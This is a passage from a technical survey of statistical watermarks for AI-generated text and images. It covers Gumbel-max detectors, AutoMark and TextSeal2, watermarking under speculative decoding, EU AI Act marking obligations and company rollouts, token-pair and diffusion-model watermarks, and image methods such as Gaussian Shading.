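For Gumbel-max, a sum of scores is a poor detector of heavily diluted signals, because a few extremely high values of U barely change a total that includes thousands of ordinary ones. With a fixed number of columns, textGrain spreads its signal across the range of U, and Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee find that the sum works in the long run wherever any detector can. The sum is sufficient because textGrain loses the concentrated signal that a better detector could exploit.

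With more columns and a generous budget, the signal moves into the upper tail, and the sum misses some watermarks that another test can find. The sum still fails whenever p + q exceeds ½, however many columns there are. If the budget is small compared with the probability of the unusual tokens, the sampler can't concentrate the signal in the tail, so the sum remains as good as any other test in the long run and additional columns don't help.

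Even where the sum works, it is less efficient than the best possible test. When edits affect a fixed share of the text, the probability of missing a watermark falls exponentially with length for both tests, but more slowly for the sum.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a detector that counts how many tokens have a U above each of many cutoffs and compares each count with a binomial distribution. The cutoffs include ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on up to about 1 − 1/n, together with an evenly spaced grid. The cutoff at the median, ½, gets at least half of the allowed false-positive rate because a widely spread signal is easiest to detect there, and the other cutoffs share the rest. This keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below its stated level for texts of any length, and in theory the test is as good as possible in all the cases above. It needs no information about Q, the budget or the amount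 of editing.

The theory doesn't establish how well the test performs on an ordinary answer. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee report no experiments. Xie and colleagues compared a plain sum with higher criticism, another test that tries many cutoffs, and the sum tended to do better up to about 1,000 tokens. The theory also assumes a fresh secret at every scored position, and extending it to texts with repeated windows is an open problem.

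### Blending keyed and fresh noise

*AutoMark*, by Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, has no blocks or columns. It starts with the secret numbers $U_w$ that Gumbel-max assigns to the tokens and blurs them with fresh noise. First it converts each $U_w$ into a value $G_w$ from a standard normal distribution. Then it draws a new standard normal value $\eta_w$ and computes

$$\tilde U_w=\Phi\left(\rho\,G_w+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta_w\right),$$

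where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative function. The token with the largest $\tilde U_w^{1/Q_w}$ wins.

The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so the blend is also standard normal and $\tilde U_w$ is uniform. Gumbel-max therefore preserves Q for every ρ between 0 and 1. The key determines all of the randomness at ρ = 1 and none of it at ρ = 0.

Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and secret numbers 0.5 and 0.9. Plain Gumbel-max always picks the less likely token. At ρ = 0.8, fresh noise of 0.5 for the first token and −1 for the second changes their numbers to 0.62 and 0.66. Raising each number to the power of 1 over its token's probability gives 0.50 and 0.26, so the likelier token is chosen. Another user with the same prompt would get different noise and might get the other token. The detector doesn't have access to the noise, so it uses the original $U_w$, which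 still tends to be high for chosen tokens.

Meta's *TextSeal* had added variety in a cruder way, by choosing between two keys with equal probability at every token. Its detector has no record of which key was used, so it averages the scores from both. This halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2, so detection takes about twice as much text as it would if the key for each token were known.

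The successor, *TextSeal2*, combines the two keys instead of choosing between them. It adds their normal values for each token and divides by √2, which gives another standard normal value, and then uses AutoMark's formula. A detector with both keys can reconstruct the combined value, which has the full correlation of ρ with the blend that selects the token. The provider could also publish one key and keep the other secret, but the public test would be weaker because a single key's value has a correlation of only ρ/√2 with the blend.

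Like β in textGrain, ρ controls how much entropy the watermark removes. Sander and colleagues prove that the amount removed always increases with ρ, and find that the evidence from the blended watermark comes close to the upper limit. The blend requires only a few operations per token, whereas textGrain must solve a transport problem after the model calculates Q and before it starts on the next token. Solving it took 1–3 milliseconds per token in Meta's implementation and 0.2–0.4 milliseconds in a minimal version.

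### Watermarks under speculative decoding

Many providers could speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. In the simplest version, the software accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, Q(x)/D(x)), where Q is the large model's distribution and D is the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token with probability proportional to max(0, Q(x) − D(x)). If it accepts every token, it draws one more from the large model.

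For example, suppose the small model gives "tea" probability 0.6, "coffee" 0.3, "water" 0.1 and "milk" 0, while the large model has the usual probabilities for the drinks. The large model accepts "tea" five times in six and always accepts "coffee" and "water". After a rejection, the software writes "water" or "milk" with equal probability. Overall, "tea" appears half the time, and every drink gets exactly its probability under Q.

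The replacement token is hard to watermark. Reusing the same secret numbers would distort the text, because the choice of the drafted token already gives some information about them. Fresh randomness avoids this distortion but leaves the replacement without a watermark. A second key would watermark the replacement but split the signal between two keys. The software could instead compare the two models' watermarked distributions, but it would then accept fewer drafted tokens.

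*TextSeal2* solves this by treating Gumbel-max as a race. Each token w has a lane of length −log $\tilde U_w$ and runs at a speed equal to its probability, and the first to finish wins. When the drafted token wins, the other tokens' remaining distances are still independent, with the same exponential distribution as at the start. This property, called memorylessness, lets the software run a second race over the remaining distances, with new speeds that produce the correct replacement probabilities. The second race still depends on the key, so the replacement carries the same watermark.

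*AutoMark* uses the same property when a window repeats. It continues the earlier race instead of switching the watermark off, which preserves the distribution of the whole response.

Sander and colleagues compared the watermarks on Qwen3.5-9B's answers to questions from ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations. They adjusted the watermarks to have equal diversity, and had Qwen3.5-0.8B draft eight tokens per round. They used block verification, a version of speculative decoding that accepts more of the draft because it checks the draft as a whole. The table gives the percentage of 200-token answers detected at a false-positive rate of 0.001.

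| Watermark | Ordinary decoding | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89 | 50 |
| TextSeal | 81 | 71 |
| AutoMark | 91 | 60 |
| textGrain | 89 | 67 |
| textGrain with its own method for speculative decoding | – | 84 |
| TextSeal2 | 91 | 89 |

With ordinary decoding, all the watermarks except the original TextSeal are within the margin of error of one another. textGrain's smaller detectable region has no visible effect here. These answers are fairly short and open-ended, and the theory predicts a disadvantage only for long, predictable texts.

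TextSeal2's lead under speculative decoding is harder to interpret because Meta was testing its own method and decided how to adapt the others. The adapted versions drew the last token of each round with a separate key. Rounds without a watermark produced 2.74 tokens on average, so the separate key affected more than a third of the text. The 22-point lead over textGrain that Sander and colleagues highlight was measured against this adaptation. textGrain's own method detected 84% of the answers, with an error margin of 6 points, so the difference from TextSeal2's 89% could be due to chance. The clearer disadvantage of textGrain's own method is that it produced 5% fewer tokens per round.

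Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a related design, announced in December 2026, that uses Gumbel-max sampling with several hidden keys, optional Gaussian blending and support for speculative decoding. The company reports detection rates of 91–95% at a false-positive rate of 0.001.

### What the EU requires and what companies deploy

The recent work on diversity and speed coincides with a legal obligation to mark generated text. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable format and ensure that it is detectable as artificial (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The Act's transparency obligations took effect on 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December (Timewell, 2026).

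A Code of Practice sets out steps for meeting these obligations, but *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to combine several kinds of marking, including digitally signed metadata. Unlike metadata, which stays with the file, a statistical watermark remains in the words when someone copies them.

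Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini and has released an open-source implementation (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic has signed the Code. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 will support marking from the start. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the marking applies wherever Claude is offered, including outside the EU. It also notes that a press release drafted by a person could acquire an AI watermark if Claude merely tidied or translated it. The watermark doesn't encode the customer's identity or the prompt.

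OpenAI chose a narrower rollout. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (5 October 2026) presents the plan as a response to the AI Act and calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. According to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026), eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU would get textGrain over the following weeks, while API customers anywhere could turn it on for selected models. Elsewhere it would be off by default.

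OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organizations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives, but anyone can use its verification tool for images and audio. Claude's detector was still in private preview in early November, according to Timewell. In *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026), Aaronson said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

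In OpenAI's own tests, at a target false-positive rate of 1%, textGrain's detector found about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was much lower for mathematics, where word choice is less free. When a quarter of the words changed, the detection rate fell to 17%. If the detector hashes a long window of preceding tokens, that would explain much of this drop. With a four-token window, replacing a quarter of the tokens at random leaves only 24% of positions with both the token and its window intact.

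## Coupling several symbols at once: token pairs, diffusion models and images

In predictable text, a sampler has more choice to work with if it couples the secret to two tokens at a time.

Suppose a model twice chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Each choice has 0.47 bits of entropy. The four possible pairs have probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, so a pair has 0.94 bits of entropy, and the most likely pair is less probable than the most likely single token. If the correlated channel gives each pair a random label, the match rate is 0.595, compared with 0.55 for a single token.

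The pair's excess over ½ is 0.095, slightly less than the combined 0.10 from scoring the two tokens separately. But the detector adds one score per pair instead of two, which reduces random variation. Reaching an expected z of 3.09 takes 265 pairs, or 529 tokens, instead of 955 tokens.

Pairing can also increase the number of tokens the detector needs. If each choice is between two equally likely tokens, a pair has two bits of entropy, but one secret bit can determine at most one of them. With two groups, the detector then needs 49 tokens instead of 38. For these two-token choices, pairing breaks even at λ of about 0.6. With four groups, the detector needs only 19 tokens when they are paired, so a watermark on pairs should use more groups or a richer score.

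### TTMark

*TTMARK* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies existing distortion-free watermarks to pairs of neighbouring tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion pairs, although very few are plausible at any point. Computing the probability of every pair requires the distribution of the second token after each possible first token.

1. Run the model and discard unlikely tokens, as most samplers do anyway. This leaves m candidates for the first token.
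2. Feed all m candidates to the model in a single pass. A mask lets each candidate draw on the preceding text but not on the other candidates, so the model treats each one as the next word of a separate text.
3. Multiply each candidate's probability by the probabilities of the tokens that could follow it.
4. Apply the watermark to these pairs and draw one.
5. Keep the stored calculations for the chosen first token, discard the rest, and run the model on the second token to start the next pair.

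If the watermark preserves the distribution of pairs on average, it preserves the distribution of both tokens and the dependence between them.

Chen and colleagues argue that pairing should multiply the z-score by about √2 in predictable text. They assume that a symbol's expected score is proportional to its entropy, so half as many symbols with twice the entropy give the same total with less noise. They also prove that no distortion-free watermark can have an expected score above

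$$\sum_x\sqrt{Q(x)\,(1-Q(x))}$$

standard deviations per symbol, and that pairing never lowers the corresponding limit for a whole text. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit for T tokens rises from 0.60√T to 0.75√T. The theorem compares upper limits and not actual watermarks, so it does not rule out losses like the one with two groups and equally likely tokens.

The table shows the percentage of 200-token texts that the detector caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote them from ordinary web text.

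| Watermark | Single tokens | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked layers of DiPmark, an unbiased reweighting | 47.0 | 68.3 | 77.0 |
| SynthID-Text | 71.8 | 87.5 | 92.8 |
| Stacked layers of the correlated channel's coupling | 73.4 | 92.0 | 93.4 |

The size of the gain agrees well with the theory. Converting the median p-values to z-scores shows that pairs raised z by factors of 1.42, 1.42 and 1.48, close to √2, and triples raised it by factors of 1.71 to 1.77, close to √3.

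Without parallel processing, a pair would take m + 1 passes instead of two. Testing many candidates together adds much less time, because a graphics processor spends most of each pass loading the model's weights. With the cautious sampling settings recommended for Qwen2.5-7B, an average of 1.4 candidates remained. Pairing then raised detection for the stacked coupling from 26% to 58%. It also slightly reduced generation time, from 0.87 to 0.80 seconds per 1,000 tokens, because the watermark's calculations ran half as often.

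### When edits shift the pairs

Replacing one token ruins the score of its whole pair. If an editor replaces a share r of the tokens at random, a pair and its window are 1 − r times as likely to survive as a single token and its window. A √2-fold advantage therefore disappears when r reaches about 29%.

Deletions cause a different problem. If the sampler wrote tokens 1 to 6 as three pairs and an editor removes token 2, a detector that pairs tokens from the start gets (1, 3) and (4, 5), neither of which the sampler ever scored. Chen and colleagues' second detector looks for the best alignment instead. At each token it can either skip the token and pay a penalty β, or score it together with the token before it:

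$$D_t=\max\big(D_{t-1}-\beta,\ D_{t-2}+z_t\big),$$

where $z_t$ is the standardized score of the pair ending at token t. In the example it can skip token 1 and recover (3, 4) and (5, 6). With β = 5, the value they used, skipping is worthwhile only if it restores several good pairs. The search also finds lucky alignments in ordinary text, so the detector has to set its threshold from unwatermarked samples and no longer has an exact p-value.

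After GPT5-Mini rephrased 30% of each passage, using pairs instead of single tokens still raised detection from 59.0% to 72.3% for SynthID-Text and from 61.9% to 80.7% for the stacked coupling, at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Triples are more sensitive to shifted boundaries and need more candidate continuations, so Chen and colleagues recommend pairs.

### A whole output as one symbol

Long enough blocks have too many possible values to list. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) avoids listing them by drawing N complete outputs from the generator and using the key to select one. Each candidate is equally likely to be selected on average over keys, so the selected output has the generator's own distribution. This works for any kind of content and needs no access to the model's probabilities.

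Selecting one of N candidate outputs limits detection, because the selected output can trigger the detector only if at least one of the candidates would. A detector that flags a share α of ordinary outputs therefore catches at most a share Nα of watermarked ones, which is 16% for 16 candidates and α = 0.01. This limit does not apply to token-by-token watermarks, which make a new selection at every token.

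### Why diffusion language models need a different secret

A diffusion language model starts with a block of masked positions and fills in several at a time, beginning with those it can predict most confidently. Some versions also revise tokens they have already written. When the model writes the fifth token, the third and fourth may still be masked or may change later. The sampler then cannot hash the preceding tokens as they will appear in the finished text, and the detector cannot tell from that text which tokens were present when the model wrote the fifth.

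*TIDEmark* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2026) gives each block a single secret value, derived from the key and either the block's number or the text of the previous block. Its main version waits until the block is complete, then redraws the whole block, using the distribution from which the model last drew each token.

The new draw uses multi-marginal optimal transport, which extends the coupling of one token and one secret to b tokens and one secret. It maximizes the expected score over joint distributions that preserve each token's recorded distribution and keep every secret value equally likely.

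The joint score can use information carried by a combination of words. Suppose the first word is equally likely to be "hot" or "cold", and the second is equally likely to be "tea" or "milk". For one secret value, the sampler produces only "hot tea" or "cold milk", and for the other only "hot milk" or "cold tea". Each word still appears half the time for either secret, so only the pair reveals which secret was used.

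With ten candidates at each of 32 positions, there are 10³² possible blocks. TIDEmark makes the problem manageable by scoring only certain pairs of positions, connected as a tree. In the simplest tree, a chain, each position is paired with the next. Each pair gets a random score from a heavy-tailed distribution, as in HeavyWater, and the block's score is the sum of these. For a chain, the solver needs 31 tables of 100 entries for each secret value. It runs Sinkhorn's algorithm, using belief propagation to sum over all possible blocks by passing subtotals along the tree. The sampler draws the first token and then each neighbour given the one before. The detector recreates the secret and adds up the pair scores without using the model.

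### What the guarantee covers

TIDEmark preserves the recorded distribution of each position, but not the joint distribution of the block. Suppose the model samples "I" when "I" and "We" are equally likely, then samples "am" with near certainty. Redrawing the first word from its recorded distribution can give "We am". TTMark avoids this because it computes the second token's probabilities separately for each possible first token.

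The guarantee also does not cover an optional tilting step, similar to HeavyWater's, or the version that watermarks tokens as the model writes them. The table compares methods that redraw completed blocks from LLaDA-Instruct. Detection is the percentage of watermarked texts caught at a 5% false-positive rate. The quality scores measure similarity to the reference code and overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L).

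| Watermark | Code: detection | Code: quality | News: detection | News: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.0 | – | 26.9 |
| TIDEmark, chain | 52.1 | 55.3 | 63.5 | 26.4 |
| TIDEmark, chain with tilting | 82.4 | 51.9 | 89.0 | 26.3 |
| HeavyWater, one position at a time | 37.0 | 54.7 | 98.0 | 23.8 |
| Gumbel-max, one position at a time | 13.3 | 57.3 | 31.0 | 26.8 |
| Red-green, one position at a time | 41.0 | 53.4 | 65.0 | 25.6 |

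The detection rates of 82–99% that Luxembourg and colleagues highlight all come from tilting. On LLaDA 2.1, a newer model, the chain without tilting detected only 29.8% of code and 50.5% of summaries. On code from LLaDA-Instruct, the untilted chain beat red-green and HeavyWater on detection and quality, which is good evidence for scoring positions jointly. The evidence from summaries is less clear, because dgMARK, which carries its signal in the order the model fills positions, detected 91.0% of them with the same quality score as the tilted chain.

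A secret based on the block's number still works well when tokens are replaced, but deletions shift tokens into the wrong block. With strong tilting on news summaries, detection was 97.5% after 20% of the tokens were randomly replaced and 70.0% after 20% were deleted. It fell to 18.0% when another model rewrote the text. Redrawing each completed block added about 9% to generation time, and watermarking tokens as the model wrote them added 27%.

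### The signs of an image's starting noise

Most image generators are also diffusion models, but they work with continuous numbers. Stable Diffusion 2.1 starts from an array of 16,384 random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. It removes noise step by step, guided by the prompt, and a decoder turns the result into a picture. With a deterministic sampler, the prompt and the starting noise determine the image.

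The sign of each standard normal number is a natural partition bit. It is positive with probability exactly ½ whatever the prompt, so its total variation distance from a fair secret bit is zero and the two can always agree. The designer therefore doesn't need random labels to guard against a lopsided distribution. The sampler takes the sign from the secret bit and draws the magnitude as usual, and the result is still standard normal.

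Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Shading*, used this coupling to hide a 256-bit message. Their method copies the message 64 times to fill the array and encrypts the copies so that the bits look random. If an encrypted bit is i and u is an ordinary random number between 0 and 1, the noise value is

$$z=\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{u+i}{2}\right),$$

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative function. For i = 1 and u = 0.4, z is 0.52. For i = 0 and the same u, it is −0.84. The formula extends to more than two equal parts, much as *QuantileMark* cuts a token distribution into equal bins.

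The detector converts the image back to an array and runs the denoising steps in reverse, usually with an empty prompt because it doesn't have the original. It reads the signs, decrypts them and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each message bit. If sign errors were independent, the majority would be wrong for fewer than one message bit in 1,000, even with 30% of the signs misread.

### Counting matches when symbols come back wrong

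Match counting works the same way for images as for text. Signs recovered from an image made without the key match the secret bits half the time, as *Dual-Guard* (2026) notes for its version of Gaussian Shading. The binomial calculation applies if the secret bits are random and independent of the image.

Exact recovery is possible for text but not for images. A text detector reads the tokens that the sampler wrote, and mismatches in unedited text arise because the model's choice was partly forced. In an image, the sign matches the secret perfectly at the start, but errors arise when the detector reads it back, because it can reverse the diffusion steps only approximately. Compression or resizing adds more errors.

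*Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) treats all these errors as random noise added to the starting array. The noise strength determines how often signs flip, which determines the capacity. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a sign flips with probability arctan(σ)/π. At σ = 1 this is ¼, which leaves 0.19 bits per number, or about 3,100 bits per image. According to the same paper, measured rankings of watermarks depend on the model, the solver, the number of reversed steps and other details of the reading process.

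Newer detectors are designed to read the signs faster. *OSI* (2026) trains a network to predict them in one step instead of reconstructing the noise gradually, and *RAIN* (2026) uses a network much smaller than the image generator.

### Fresh signs for every image

Gaussian Shading's guarantee covers one image. If a provider reuses the key and message, every image starts with the same signs and only the magnitudes vary. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, found that images from the same prompt were then visibly more alike. They also noticed that the code for Gaussian Shading's original quality test appeared to draw a new key for every image, which hides the problem.

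Their own watermark draws a new codeword from a pseudorandom code for each image and uses it as the signs of the numbers in the starting noise. This is Christ and Gunn's strategy, with the noise replacing a language model's random choices. The detector gives more weight to numbers far from zero, since a small reading error is unlikely to change their sign.

Gunn and colleagues compared image quality by FID, a distance between collections of images for which lower is better. On a set of Stable Diffusion prompts, FID was 63.5 without a watermark, 63.7 with their pseudorandom-code watermark and 69.9 with Gaussian Shading. A classifier trained on 7,500 images of each kind detected Gaussian Shading perfectly but did no better than chance on the pseudorandom code. Strong JPEG compression reduced detection of the pseudorandom code from 100% to 94%, at a 1% false-positive rate. The code carried 512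 bits robustly and about 2,500 in unaltered images. However, the experiments used smaller parameters than the security proof requires, and Gunn and colleagues advise against relying on those parameters where undetectability is critical.

*Gaussian Shading++* (2025) combines the two designs. A pseudorandom code carries a 32-bit seed, alongside an encrypted message like the original's.

### Forgery and the unused magnitudes

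Anyone with a similar model can, without any secret, recover the approximate noise from one watermarked image and use it to generate a different picture that carries a valid watermark. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the magnitudes of the noise to detect such forgeries. The magnitudes are independent of the signs, so they can carry a second message without weakening the one in the signs.

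The software generates a draft image, computes a short code describing its content, and writes an encrypted version of that code into the magnitudes. A 0 bit leaves a magnitude as it is, while a 1 bit moves it from its percentile to the opposite one, for example from the 20th (0.25) to the 80th (1.28). This doesn't change the distribution of magnitudes. The software then generates the final image from the original signs and the new magnitudes. If a detector later finds valid signs but a code that doesn't match the image's content, it reports a forgery.

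The method accepted none of the photographs altered to carry a stolen watermark, while SemBind, an earlier defence, accepted up to 55.0% of them. The new method still accepted at least 99% of genuine images, with a false-positive rate of one in a million.

### Image generators that write tokens

Some image generators produce tokens from a fixed vocabulary of visual patterns, either one at a time or in stages from coarse to fine. They have a next-token distribution, so the correlated channel could work on them unchanged. *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models* (2025) uses the same definition of "distortion-free" as work on text watermarks. *UniMark* (2026) is designed to embed messages in both kinds of generator without retraining.

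Recovery is again difficult because the detector must convert the image back into tokens. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) found that about a third of them change even if nobody has edited the image. If these errors were independent, a four-token window and the token after it would all survive only 13% of the time, and the detector would need about 58 times as many tokens. *ClusterMark* (2025) gives similar visual tokens the same label, so confusing them does no harm. But as with *PASA*'s word clusters, the choice between two tokens in a cluster then provides no evidence of a watermark.

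*BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) works with individual bits instead. Infinity is an image generator whose tokens are strings of 32 to 64 bits. After conversion to an image and back, only 2.4% of its tokens are unchanged, but 77.4% of the bits are. Since half of all bits would agree by chance, a test that counts matching bits would keep about 55% of its excess matches over chance and need 3.3 times as many bits as it would without the conversion.

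BitMark divides short bit sequences into a green and a red list and adds a constant to the logit of whichever next bit completes a green sequence. The detector compares the share of green sequences with the 50% expected by chance. Adding the constant distorts the model's probabilities, as the red-green watermark does in text. The binary sampling channel of Chao and colleagues could be used with the same generator without changing any bit's average probability. Its secret bits could depend on each image bit's position, so misreading neighbouring bits would not affect them, but cropping the image would misalign them.
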